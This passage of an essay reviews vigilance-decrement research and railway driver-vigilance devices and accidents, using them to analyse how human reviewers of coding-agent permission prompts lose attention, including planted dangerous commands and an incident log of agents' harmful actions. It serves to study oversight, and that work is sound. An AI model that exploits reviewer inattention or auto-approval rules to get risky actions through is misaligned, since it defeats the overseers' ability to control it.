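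In a 2017 reply, Fraulini and four colleagues criticised Thomson's team on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree that the team ignored large parts of the literature, and call a wholesale rejection of sensitivity loss "unwarranted". But they accept that very low false-alarm rates and periods of inattention can both make sensitivity appear to decline when it has not.

A newer method separates these possibilities by varying how obvious the target is. Suppose participants must report when two dots are further apart than a set distance. For each separation x, researchers record the share of trials on which people report a target, and fit a curve of the form

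P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ((x − c) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The criterion c sets the curve's position, and a stricter criterion moves it to the right. The noise σ in the person's judgement sets its slope, so lower sensitivity makes the curve flatter. The lapse rate λ lowers its ceiling, because an inattentive person misses even unmistakable targets. If λ is 10%, people report only 90% of them. The guess rate γ raises the floor, because people sometimes report a target when there is plainly none.

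McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used psychometric curves with 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later work has mostly not found the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) reanalysed data from 553 people who had taken a different test and found changes in the criterion and lapse rate.

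In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people under conditions meant to bring out a loss of sensitivity, with moving visual noise and 40 trials a minute. They found decisive evidence that participants adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal over time, lapsed more and guessed less, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The team also reanalysed an earlier study and found that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a badly specified statistical model.

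This is the best evidence so far, and it supports Broadbent and Gregory's view with lapses added. The feedback experiment is evidence against that view, since sensitivity fell considerably. But its measure of sensitivity, based on detections and false alarms, did not separate out lapses, so inattention may account for some of the fall.

Permission prompts also arrive too slowly to meet Parasuraman's conditions. In a 1977 review, he and Davies found losses of sensitivity in memory-dependent tasks when events came 2.5 seconds apart or less. Even the developer who complained to Salerno and colleagues about clicking every ten seconds had four times that long between prompts. Judging a command relies on memory, because the reviewer must compare it with what the agent was supposed to do. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues found a sizeable average loss of 0.78 for slow tasks that combined memory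 with letters, numbers or other symbols, but it had only three such conditions. If the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers reflects any real decline, a stricter criterion or more lapses therefore seem likelier causes than a loss of sensitivity.

A company could check this with the curve method by planting commands that range from mildly suspicious to blatant. Anthropic planted only clearly dangerous commands, which can reveal a low ceiling but little about the rest of the curve.

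### Why would people stop paying attention?

Psychologists disagree about what causes these changes. In resource-depletion theories, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) defended this view against the idea that watchers become mindless. They measured the workload and stress people reported on a traditional watch and on a version other researchers had designed to encourage mindless responding, and argued that both demand effort.

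Mind-wandering theories, by contrast, start from the observation that the task is too dull to hold attention. In one version, people have as much attention as they did at the start but less control over it, so their thoughts drift. Cost-benefit theories treat disengagement as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People keep weighing the value of watching the clock against the value of thinking about something else, and watching the clock gradually comes to seem less worthwhile.

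The theories have different implications for how to keep a reviewer engaged:

| Explanation | Breaks | Incentives | More interesting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Help, because the supply recovers | Help little once the supply has run low | Helps little unless it also takes less effort |
| Mind wandering | Help by bringing attention back to the task | Help if they strengthen control over attention | Helps, because thoughts have less reason to drift |
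| Cost-benefit choice | Help if people use them for what they would rather be doing | Help by making attention worth more | Helps by making attention cost less |

All of the theories predict that breaks help, so studies of breaks cannot distinguish between them. Studies of incentives and interest are more informative. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new papers, summarises two sets of experiments on motivation, by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues. Both found that greater motivation and interest slowed the growth of media multitasking and mind wandering over time and reduced the decline in performance. Schwartzman and colleagues also found that people had more thoughts unrelated to the task as their performance fell, even over short periods.

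These results count against the simplest depletion theory, in which a tired watcher has no mental resources left. They do not rule out a limited supply that people draw on more when they care, and the decline shrank without necessarily disappearing. Smilek and Lupiáñez, who both worked on the editorial, are not neutral either. Smilek helped write the 2016 critique of sensitivity loss, and Lupiáñez helped write the reanalysis that pointed to criterion and lapses. Even so, they conclude that several causes act together, which fits the evidence better than any one theory alone.

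Detections may also decline without tiredness or boredom, because people begin an experiment expecting more signals than they get and become less ready to report one as they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 Craig found strong support for this explanation in the results of 30 published studies. Experimenters had often encouraged this false expectation. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, noted that participants typically practised with signals that came much more often than in the watch itself.

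A developer who has used a coding agent for months has already learned that dangerous requests are rare. If expectation causes most of the decline, they may show little change between morning and evening, because their criterion for flagging a request was already strict when the day began. Breaks would then help very little, and a steady catch rate over the day would not prove that the developer was reviewing carefully.

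### From the rare response to the rare refusal

In a classic watch-keeping task, people do nothing most of the time and press a button when they notice a signal, so a lapse produces no response. At an approval checkpoint, the reviewer has to answer every request and only the dangerous ones call for a "no", so a lapse produces a "yes".

Robertson and colleagues introduced the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) in 1997 in a study of people with brain injuries. Digits appear one at a time at a steady rate, and participants press a key for every digit except one, often the 3. Pressing for that digit is an error of commission. If the digits 1 to 9 are equally common, participants should press eight times out of nine, so pressing soon becomes a habit. People with brain injuries made more errors than others. Among healthy people, those who reported more everyday slips of attention also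 made more errors.

Everyone who takes the SART can tell a 3 from a 5, so the errors are a poor measure of eyesight or expertise. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study in which Bedi, Russell and Helton attribute the errors to a bias towards pressing and consider the digits too easy to distinguish for a good test of vigilance. Skinner and Giesbrecht similarly object that success depends on stopping a movement that has become automatic, as well as on staying attentive. They add that versions requiring few responses do not produce a robust decline over time.

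These are good reasons not to use the SART to study radar operators, but they make it more relevant to permission prompts. Clicking "yes" is also a practised movement, and a developer may recognise a bad command just after approving it. But the SART sets the pace and rewards quick pressing, while reviewers can take as long as they like over a prompt. The SART's target digit also appears about once in nine trials, and dangerous commands may be a hundred times rarer. An error rate from the SART would therefore be a poor estimate of how often a developer approves a dangerous command.

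A closer match would have people answer every item but give a different answer to the unusual ones. Participants in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) judged each image in a stream as "short" or "long". Nine in ten images lasted 1.64 seconds and the rest 2.04 seconds. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, people answered "long" less often, both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Their criterion for answering "long" became stricter, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. They also left more images unanswered, but this did not explain the shift.

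In the similar test that Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed, participants press a key on most trials to show which way an arrow points. On about a quarter of trials, the arrow sits slightly above or below its usual place, and they must press a different key. As time passes, people report fewer displaced arrows and make fewer false reports. In one study that Klein and Feltmate describe, an index of sensitivity, where 1 is perfect, fell only from about 0.926 to 0.905, which the researchers did not count as a significant decline.

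People in both tasks had to answer throughout, and they still drifted towards the usual answer. Requiring a click for every action is therefore unlikely to keep a reviewer's judgement steady. But this drift took place over minutes, and Shalev notes that nobody knows whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon. The participants also risked nothing comparable to losing a database.

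### Is the decline an artefact of dull tasks?

Shalev concludes from Mackworth's work that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. If that were true of every task, no approval scheme that relied on constant attention could work for long. But Teichner, after comparing 37 studies of simple visual signals, wrote in 1972 that the decline was "more presumed than established". When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving displays like Mackworth's clock produced larger declines, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. A permission prompt stays still until someone answers it, so it should not tire the eyes in that way.

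He also found that researchers had seldom established how many signals their participants could detect when fresh. In some studies, people detected far more signals during the watch than in the test before it, so it is unclear what baseline any decline should be measured against.

More complex tasks have given mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal. Fisk and Schneider found that after several hundred practice trials, people could perform some detection tasks automatically and without decline.

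Automatic detection of that kind requires targets that look the same every time. A developer could perhaps learn to spot one particular deletion command without effort, but such training would not help much with the harmful actions in Anthropic's incident log, which resembled reasonable problem-solving and did not look alike.

Evidence from real work is limited. The best-known evidence for a real decline comes from wartime radar operators, who were missing submarines before anyone had designed a laboratory task. Industrial inspection also offers some support. In a 1977 review of about 30 applications of signal detection theory, roughly half of them industrial, John Swets found that people's criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter with time. Their sensitivity was unlikely to decline in typical conditions, and fell by about 20% where it did.

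Accident records are limited evidence that attention declines over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) lists railway and aviation accidents, missed threats at security checks and medical errors among the consequences of failed attention. Such cases show that attention fails at work, but not that it fails more often in the second hour than in the first. Showing that would require knowing how many dangers people faced in each hour, including those they caught.

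Decline does not seem inevitable. The performance of Adams's monitors hardly fell over several hours, and interruptions, feedback and interest can improve performance. These findings make it likely that dull tasks exaggerate the decline. But reviewing routine commands can also be dull, and the developer usually has more appealing work waiting, so dullness may be one of the more realistic features of the laboratory tasks.

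## The vigilance button in locomotive cabs

A freight train driver may pass green signals for hours before meeting a red one. To check that the driver can still respond, many locomotives have a vigilance device (called an alerter on American railroads) that brakes the train unless the driver regularly shows activity. Engineers have redesigned it several times because drivers, deliberately or not, kept satisfying it without paying attention to the signals.

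### Pedals that a slumped leg can hold

The oldest design, the deadman control, requires constant pressure on a handle or pedal, on the theory that a driver who collapses will let go. On the Tangara, a Sydney commuter train that entered service in 1988, the driver could either keep a handle twisted or hold a foot pedal in a middle position. If the driver did neither, the train cut its power and applied the emergency brakes. Pressing the pedal too hard counted as failing to hold it.

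On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, at full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's report *Waterfall* concluded that a medical condition had very probably incapacitated the driver soon after the train left the station. The deadman pedal should have stopped the train at that point.

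The driver weighed about 118 kg. Three police volunteers of his height and weight sat in a simulator and pretended to be unconscious. The weight of their legs held the pedal in place when both feet were forward on it, and one foot was enough when their legs were crossed. Measurements on the crashed train and five others help to explain this. A driver had to press deliberately to set the pedal, with a force of 84 to 96 newtons. The pedal then stayed set until the force dropped to somewhere between 39 and 54 newtons, so a limp leg could hold it with about half the initial force.

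Railway staff had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor warned the Tangara project manager that the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce this at first, then calculated in 1991 that only a driver heavier than 115 kg could do it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369 and the empty express electric* (2001), on a 2001 collision at Footscray in Melbourne, contains a similar warning about pedals on that city's trains.

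Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a signalling flag between it and the desk. The Waterfall investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars of a random sample, although maintenance workers may have made some of them. Like a coding agent's saved rule for every command beginning with "python", the flag stick supplied the required answer whether or not anyone was paying attention.

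### Pressing between spells of light sleep

A timed device requires the driver to repeat an action, which a limp leg or a flag stick cannot do. Germany's federal railway used one called Sifa. The driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it at least once every 35 seconds. Without a release, a lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the brakes come on at 35. Letting go for more than five seconds also stops the train.

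The railway treated correct operation of Sifa as a guarantee that the driver was fit to drive. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) doubted this in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*. They talked informally to about 50 drivers, who said that working the device became instinctive within a few days and "second nature" after several months. Some described drivers who had their eyes shut, snored or let their heads drop, yet still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Most drivers preferred to release it every 10 to 20 seconds, long before the lamp was due.

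The team then put volunteers in a dark, silent room with a Sifa pedal and horn and recorded their brain activity. The volunteers kept their eyes closed and had only the pedal to attend to. One recording shows long stretches of deep drowsiness and light sleep, during which the person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. More detailed recordings suggest that the person woke just enough to work the pedal, with signs of waking shortly before a release and a return to sleep-like activity within seconds.

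Peter and colleagues cautioned against drawing general conclusions from these sample recordings. People with their eyes closed in a silent room are also much more likely to fall asleep than drivers in a cab, so the experiment doesn't show how often drivers doze at the pedal. But the railway had claimed a guarantee, which a single clear exception refutes.

The drivers' accounts also suggest that when Sifa forced a train to brake, the driver was often busy rather than drowsy. Forced braking was extremely rare, and most of it happened during slow running and shunting, when drivers had too much else to do to keep up with the pedal. They seldom failed to release the pedal at full speed on a quiet line, where drowsiness is a greater danger.

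### Two presses before the Beresfield collision

On the morning of 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train weighing 7,596 tonnes ran into the back of another coal train at Beresfield, near Newcastle in New South Wales. The weather was fine and the track was straight. The driver and an assistant, called the observer, jumped from the locomotive and suffered serious injuries.

The locomotive had a timed vigilance button. After 60 seconds without a press or a firm use of the brakes, a light began to flash. A bell joined it 17 seconds later, and after another 17 seconds the brakes came on. The driver therefore had 94 seconds between one press and automatic braking. NSW Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision* gives these times from the train's data recorder:

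| Time | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | Train passes a caution signal | 45 km/h |
| 06:30:54 | Driver or observer presses the vigilance button | |
| 06:31:20 | Driver or observer presses it again | |
| 06:31:46 | Train passes a stop signal | 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Driver applies the emergency brakes | 62 km/h |
| 06:32:25 | Train hits the stationary train | 50 km/h |

Neither man could remember what the signals had shown, but extensive tests found no fault in them. Between the caution signal and the stop signal, the train sped up by 18 km/h while the recorder logged two apparently normal presses of the vigilance button. The second press came 26 seconds after the first, too soon for a warning light to have prompted it. Each man had a button, and the recorder did not show which one was pressed, although both said the person in the driving seat usually did it.

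The investigators thought the driver was unlikely to have been asleep. He had waved back to the driver of an oncoming train near the previous station. They thought fatigue had probably produced "automatic behaviour", a state in which people carry on with simple, familiar tasks but cannot respond quickly to more critical ones. The evidence for this is indirect. A computer model based on the crew's shifts gave them a fatigue score of 83 to 84, just above the recommended maximum of 80, and ordinary daydreaming could have produced the same recorder data. The observer's job included watching for signals, but he had worked the same shifts, so whatever reduced the driver's attention probably reduced his too.

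Reflexive pressing was part of the problem, but the timer was also too slow. If the driver had lost consciousness immediately after the second press, the light would have come on five seconds before the collision and the brakes 29 seconds after it. Without the second press, the brakes would still have come on three seconds too late. Equipment that applied the brakes at the red signal would have stopped the train about 100 metres short of the point of impact, since the signal was 678 metres from that point and the investigators estimated that the train needed 579 metres to stop from 63 km/h.

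After the accident, researchers at Monash University studied vigilance devices on the same company's trains, using interviews and video from the cabs. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) summarises their 1998 findings. Drivers had learned to press before the light came on, so they no longer needed to look at it. The researchers heard of drivers pressing an imaginary button in the car on the way home or, while asleep, on their partner.

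Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, reported that crews could work the device largely without conscious attention. They recommended improvements, which they expected to reduce but not eliminate the possibility of a similar accident. Their evidence covers how drivers used the button, but not how many signals they missed while pressing it or whether drivers who pressed early missed more than others.

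Unlike in ordinary habituation, the drivers kept responding promptly and reliably, but they stopped doing the looking that was supposed to come first. A developer who clicks "yes" as soon as a permission prompt appears may have changed in the same way.

### When other controls reset the timer

Many later devices restart the timer whenever the driver moves the throttle, the brakes or certain other controls. This spares a busy driver unnecessary presses and makes the device less likely to stop the train while the driver is plainly working, as Sifa did during shunting. The design assumes that any such movement shows the driver is paying attention.

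A collision at Macdona, Texas, on 28 June 2004 showed that this can be wrong. A Union Pacific freight train hit a BNSF train, and hazardous material escaped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collision to fatigue, which had kept the Union Pacific crew from responding properly to signals. Yet the engineer (train driver) could still work the controls and reset the alerter. In a passage that ATSB quotes, the NTSB called both actions "highly practiced, nearly reflexive". A person falling asleep could continue them after losing the ability to work out what a signal required.

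In Arkansas ten years later, the alerter counted events that involved no human action as crew activity. At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie. Both southbound crew members died, and both northbound crew members were seriously injured. The NTSB concluded in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* that the southbound crew had fallen asleep and failed to respond to signals to slow down and stop.

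The southbound locomotive had an automatic horn. One push of a foot pedal made it repeat the long-long-short-long pattern for road crossings until the engineer pushed the pedal again. On this series of 40 locomotives, each blast reset the alerter as though the engineer had sounded the horn by hand. The engineer switched the automatic horn on nearly five minutes before the collision, and it ran for just over four minutes. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said that alerters "were acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs", according to ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015).

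It is uncertain whether correct wiring would have saved the crew. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railroad regulator, identified two intervals when the alerter could have sounded and, if no one responded, braked the train (*Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action*, 2015). The NTSB told railroads that the crew would have received at least three warnings, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*. The FRA said it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, but the NTSB later listed the automatic horn as a contributing factor.

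A drowsy engineer might have answered an alarm by reflex. Someone switched the horn off 44 seconds before the impact, so at least one practised action continued until late in the approach. At that speed the alerter probably waited 53 seconds before sounding, so even a correctly wired one would have stayed silent until the impact.

Union Pacific modified the locomotives. US rules now require the engineer to act directly to reset the alerter, and since January 2017 they have covered every lead locomotive that runs faster than 25 mph, whatever its age. The records of coding agents similarly need to separate commands that a developer approved from commands that a saved rule let through. If a company counts both as developer approvals, it will overestimate how much human review took place.

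### Activity without attention

The FRA's analysts had described the underlying flaw in 1998, in a passage that ATSB reproduces. A driver has to be awake in order to pay attention, but an awake driver may be thinking about something else. A device that detects physical activity can therefore face four situations:

| | Engineer is attending to the task | Engineer is not attending to the task |
|---|---|---|
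| Device detects activity | The train continues, as it should | The train continues, and the device misses the danger |
| Device detects no activity | The device gives a needless alarm and may stop the train | The device gives an alarm and stops the train if nobody responds |

Macdona belongs in the top right cell, and Beresfield very probably does too. Sifa's forced stops during shunting belong in the bottom left. A more reliable button or a louder alarm doesn't help in the top right cases, because the driver is already doing what the device requires.

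Defenders of vigilance devices can point to the bottom right cell. According to Australia's standard for onboard train protection, the devices are effective at stopping a train when the driver has neither performed a linked task nor responded to an alert. The standard also includes drivers' reports that an alert can wake them up. The German brain recordings support this, since the horn roused a person from light sleep.

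Waterfall is the clearest case in favour of such devices. A study for the official inquiry concluded that a vigilance device like those on the state's double-deck intercity trains would have slowed the Tangara enough to keep it upright. But only about 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and when the train passed a signal on the way to the curve, so Beresfield's 94-second cycle would not have finished by then. The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators therefore warned against treating a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for a deadman control, which can act as soon as the driver lets go.

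A shorter cycle detects a driver's collapse sooner but requires more presses. One Australian freight operator, Pacific National, has locomotives that can wait 40 seconds when a driver works alone, then show a light for 10 seconds and add a sound for another 10 before braking. At 80 km/h, a train covers 1.3 km in that minute, compared with 2.1 km in Beresfield's 94 seconds. But a driver who touches no other control has to press up to 90 times an hour instead of 60. In ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a confidential reporter claimed that cycles shorter than 60 seconds increase fatigue and the likelihood of missed signals. This claim is not a finding, but drivers had told Peter's team of leg pain and backache that some blamed on years of working the Sifa pedal.

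Vigilance devices are thus a reasonable check that somebody in the cab can still move, but operators sometimes expected more of them. Pacific National stated in its procedure that the devices helped crews to "remain alert at all times", and listed them in its safety system as a control for fatigue. Similarly, a company that makes a user click every few minutes to keep an agent running would learn that someone was at the keyboard, but little about whether they understood what the agent was doing.

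### Would random timing help?

The Beresfield investigators recommended that a vigilance device require specific responses at random times. The Monash researchers agreed that a fixed interval was a "fundamental flaw", because drivers could press the button before the light came on. By 2009 Pacific National had fitted random timers to most of its locomotives and intended to fit them to the rest.

The New South Wales rail safety regulator was less convinced, arguing in 2006 that drivers respond automatically to the prompt, whatever the interval between prompts. A driver who cannot predict the light can still press the button by reflex when it appears.

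Random timing also achieves little if early presses reset the timer. If the light comes on after a random wait of 30 to 90 seconds, a driver who presses every 15 seconds, as many Sifa users did, will never see it. Tests on one class of Pacific National locomotive, which has a fixed timer, found no limit on how many times a driver could postpone the light by pressing early.

Australia's standard now allows at most one early press per cycle, and the device ignores any others until something else resets the timer. A driver can press once in advance, such as when approaching a station, but cannot keep the light off indefinitely by pressing in a rhythm. The limit makes random timing more useful, since the driver must eventually wait for a prompt that could come at any moment, but neither measure makes the driver look at the track.

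These arguments remain largely untested. The ATSB knew of no research comparing fixed with random timing, or devices that accept early presses with devices that don't. Counting prompt responses would not test the arguments, because drivers who press the button by reflex also respond promptly. A useful trial would randomly assign drivers to the designs in a simulator, run long night sessions, and count how many rare stop signals they missed.

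Devices could also make more use of how long drivers take to respond. In August 2019 a Pacific National driver who was probably asleep passed a red signal at Beckwith, Western Australia, while still acknowledging alerts. In the preceding minutes, the driver had responded only after the sound began, not to the light alone. Responses also slowed before the fatal collision at Jumperkine that December. Both locomotives had fixed timers that treated a response one second before braking the same as an immediate one. Two cases cannot show how often alert drivers respond just as slowly, so we don't know how many false alarms a stricter rule would cause. With permission prompts, the suspicious change would be towards answers too fast for anyone to have read the command.

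### Cameras that watch the driver

Another approach is to detect sleepiness directly. In November 2016 an early-morning tram derailed at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, killing seven passengers and injuring 61. Britain's rail accident investigators thought the driver might have lost awareness after a microsleep, a sleep of a few seconds that the person may not notice. The tram operator later installed cameras that track drivers' eyes and heads and set off an alert when they detect signs of sleep or distraction.

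The problem has continued on Britain's main lines. In *High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*, Leach describes a freight train that ran into the back of another near Doncaster in July 2022, most likely because of fatigue, and a passenger train that hit the buffers at London Bridge in December 2024 after a suspected microsleep. Leach is head of human factors at RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, which was running trials of driver monitoring with several operators in February 2026. The equipment alerts the driver and records when microsleeps occur, so operators can look for causes such as early starts or badly timed breaks. Leach said the trials were in their "early days" and gave no figures for microsleeps detected, false alarms or accidents avoided.

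A camera has an advantage over a button because a driver cannot meet its check by moving a foot, but it still measures an outward sign of attention. The Beresfield investigators cited studies in which tired people drove while asleep with their eyes open, and some truck drivers showed the brain activity of light sleep for up to 20 seconds while driving. A system that relies on closed eyelids would miss those episodes. It would also miss an awake driver who looks straight at a signal while thinking about something else. Eye monitoring in cars has the same problem.

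### Britain's warning horn and automatic stop

The Beresfield investigators thought the best vigilance device would recognise caution and stop signals and brake the train unless the driver explicitly acknowledged them. Britain had used such a system, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), for decades. It has magnets in the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. If it shows caution or stop, a horn sounds, and the driver must press a button within about two seconds or the brakes come on. A disc in the cab then turns yellow and black to remind the driver of the warning they acknowledged.

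The Automatic Warning System (AWS) fixes one weakness of the timed button, because each horn relates to something on the line ahead. But the same horn sounds for caution and stop signals, and a driver following another train may cancel it at signal after signal without reaching a red. Once the driver cancels the horn, AWS does nothing to prevent the train from passing the signal.

In 2010, a freight train rolled backwards out of control in Cumbria. British investigators, quoted by ATSB, reported that the driver had begun to use the train's controls less often and to cancel warnings from AWS and the vigilance device more often. They noted that cancelling frequent warnings becomes habitual, especially when people are less alert and the work is monotonous.

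The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain's railways had largely installed by the end of 2003, adds an automatic stop. When a signal shows red, transmitters in the track beside it switch on and trigger the brakes of any train that passes over them. At many signals, another pair of transmitters further back checks the train's speed. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time runs out, the brakes come on. With a one-second timer and transmitters 20 metres apart, the system would stop any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Pressing the AWS button does not release the brakes. A driver who has permission to pass a red signal must use a separate override beforehand.

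The estimated risk from trains passing red signals in Britain fell by roughly 90% in the decade after 2001, and the industry gives TPWS much of the credit. Better training and changes to signals also contributed. The estimate reflects how serious each incident could have become, so it isn't a count of accidents prevented. The number of red signals passed fell much less than the risk, as one would expect from a system that often acts only after the driver has made the mistake.

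Automatic braking also needs enough track to stop the train. At Footscray in 2001, a mechanism beside a red signal applied the brakes of a train whose driver was probably incapacitated or asleep. The train still hit the one ahead 15 seconds later, but braking had cut its speed from about 77 to 33 km/h and removed roughly four-fifths of its kinetic energy. Two passengers went to hospital with minor injuries. At Beresfield, where braking began only after the driver saw the other train, it removed about a third of the energy. After Footscray, the ATSB recommended reviewing the distance between signals and the hazards beyond them.

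TPWS has similar limits. It may not stop a very fast train in time, and the rules required it mainly at signals that protect junctions, so an ordinary signal on plain track, like those at Beresfield, might not have it. More complete systems continuously calculate whether the train can still stop before the signal. The NTSB concluded that a working system of this kind, known in the United States as positive train control, would have prevented the Arkansas collision.

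TPWS also lets the driver restart the train after it has held the brakes on for about a minute. The rules require the driver to contact the signaller first, but some drivers have reset the system and carried on without doing so, which British railway staff call "reset and continue". These drivers may believe that the equipment is faulty, or that they were slow to cancel an AWS horn, when they have in fact passed a red signal and another train may be ahead. Newer cab displays have a separate indicator for a passed stop signal, which makes it harder to mistake the cause, but safety still depends on the driver reading the indicator and calling the signaller before moving.

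## Train controllers with the power to stop a train: Jumperkine and Ladbroke Grove

On a line without automatic braking, a train that has passed a red signal keeps going until the driver notices or someone else intervenes, usually a train controller (called a signaller in Britain). The controller works in a distant control room, setting routes for several trains at once. If one of them passes a red signal, the controller gets an alarm and has the authority to stop the train.

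Early on 24 December 2019, at Jumperkine in Western Australia, neither the driver nor the controller stopped a train in time, although the driver was still pressing the vigilance button and the controller had an alarm on the screen.

### Thirty-three green signals

Freight train 7MP5 left West Merredin for Perth at 10:07 p.m. with only the driver aboard. After Tammin, the driver passed 33 green signals in a row, over more than two hours and about 158 km. Ahead, at Jumperkine, a grain train was waiting for another freight train to pass in the opposite direction. It was protected by a yellow signal and, 4.2 km further on, a red one.

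The driver had little reason to expect a red. In the month before the accident, about 98% of trains reached that signal when it was green or yellow, and a long run of greens usually means the line ahead is empty. The ATSB thought that expecting a green or yellow might have played a part but put more weight on fatigue. It was 2 a.m., and the driver had probably slept five or six hours in the previous 24.

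The vigilance device was on the 40-second cycle for lone drivers, with a light first and a sound ten seconds later. The train's data recorder shows that the driver usually responded to the light at the start of the journey. In the 35 minutes before the red signal, most responses came only after the sound had started. For about the last six minutes, the driver did nothing but press the device's button.

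| Time | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 01:56:10 | Train passes the yellow signal | 75 km/h |
| 01:59:05 | Driver presses the vigilance button for the last time | |
| 01:59:24 | Train passes the red signal | 72 km/h |
| 01:59:25 | Control centre's computer logs an alarm | |
| 01:59:30 | Train crosses a set of points, and the driver brakes lightly soon after | 72 km/h |
| 02:00:00 | Headlights pick out the grain train, and the driver applies the emergency brake | 59 km/h |
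| 02:00:07 | Controller begins to call the driver | |
| 02:00:12 | Train hits the grain train | 41 km/h |

The red signal was in view for about 17 seconds, and the driver did not react to it. The driver did brake lightly, apparently in response to the clunk of the wheels on the points. The ATSB thinks the sound reminded the driver of a 30 km/h speed limit there, because a driver who knew that a train was standing ahead would have braked harder. The collision burst the last grain wagon, and grain poured into the cab and suffocated the driver. The cab had otherwise kept enough space to survive in.

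The ATSB suggested that future vigilance devices could recognise a pattern of slowing responses and trigger a further intervention. At Jumperkine, such a device could have had up to about 40 responses to analyse over 35 minutes, because a driver who answers only after the sound starts presses the button every 50 to 60 seconds. The device could compare these with the same driver's responses earlier in the shift, to avoid singling out drivers who are always slow.

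It could act on that evidence without braking the train, by sending a message to the controller, who could call the driver and arrange a rest. A call at 1:40 a.m. would have come nearly 20 minutes before the red signal, and a few false alarms would have led only to a few short conversations. In 2019, the locomotive's recorder stored the response times, but the controller did not know about them.

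Pacific National, which ran the train, has instead fitted random timers to this class of locomotive. They would probably have made little difference that night. The driver did not often press early, and the ATSB did not find that the fixed timing had contributed to the accident. The company also put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 a.m. as an interim measure. It tried a wearable fatigue monitor, a reaction test before shifts and a system for detecting signals, but judged none reliable enough to adopt.

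### Forty-two seconds in the control room

The controller had done the job since 2010 and was eight hours into a 12-hour night shift, in charge of about six main-line trains. The controller recalled looking at the screen when the alarm appeared and trying to call the driver soon afterwards. Records show that about 42 seconds passed between the alarm and the attempted call, and the ATSB could not establish what happened in that time.

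At 72 km/h the train needed about 516 metres to stop under emergency braking, and the grain train stood about 800 metres beyond the signal. The brakes had to go on within about 14 seconds of the train passing the signal, or slightly later because the driver was already slowing. Those seconds had to cover the alarm, the controller's decision, the radio call and the driver's reaction. The ATSB estimated that an emergency call within 9 seconds and braking within 12 would probably have prevented the collision or made it minor. It was less sure that anyone could have achieved this with such a tired driver.

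Australia's template for railway rules required controllers to act "immediately" when a train overran its limits. Arc Infrastructure, which managed the line, had based its own rule on the template but required immediate action only from train crews. Neither rule required the controller to make an emergency call. That duty fell to the crew of the overrunning train, who cannot perform it if they have not noticed the red signal. Arc's risk register listed controllers' vigilance as one of the protections against overruns, but the company had not set a target for their response times and did not monitor them.

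The alarm did not stand out either. It had no sound to distinguish it from the system's other alarms, and an unrelated message about an unknown train had appeared four seconds earlier. It could also go off for harmless reasons, such as maintenance work, an equipment fault, or a train that the controller had authorised to pass the signal. Controllers would typically rule these out before treating an alarm as real.

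Even a real overrun was seldom an emergency. Arc's review of 2010 to 2019 counted 976 trains passing red signals. The signal had changed back to red as the train approached in 535 cases, and the driver had misjudged the stop in 220. The driver had missed the signal completely in only 11. A controller who assumed the driver already knew and was stopping would nearly always have been right.

Complete misses therefore happened about once a year across the network, too rarely for controllers to learn from experience how to handle them. Supervisors had observed this controller in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found nothing wrong, but a company can learn little from ordinary shifts about how someone will handle an emergency. The ATSB does not report how often controllers had practised for emergencies. Arc did not open a centre for simulating them until 2022.

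The controller said the night had not been busy, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Eight quiet hours might have dulled attention, as they can in the laboratory, but the control room had nothing like the driver's vigilance button to record alertness.

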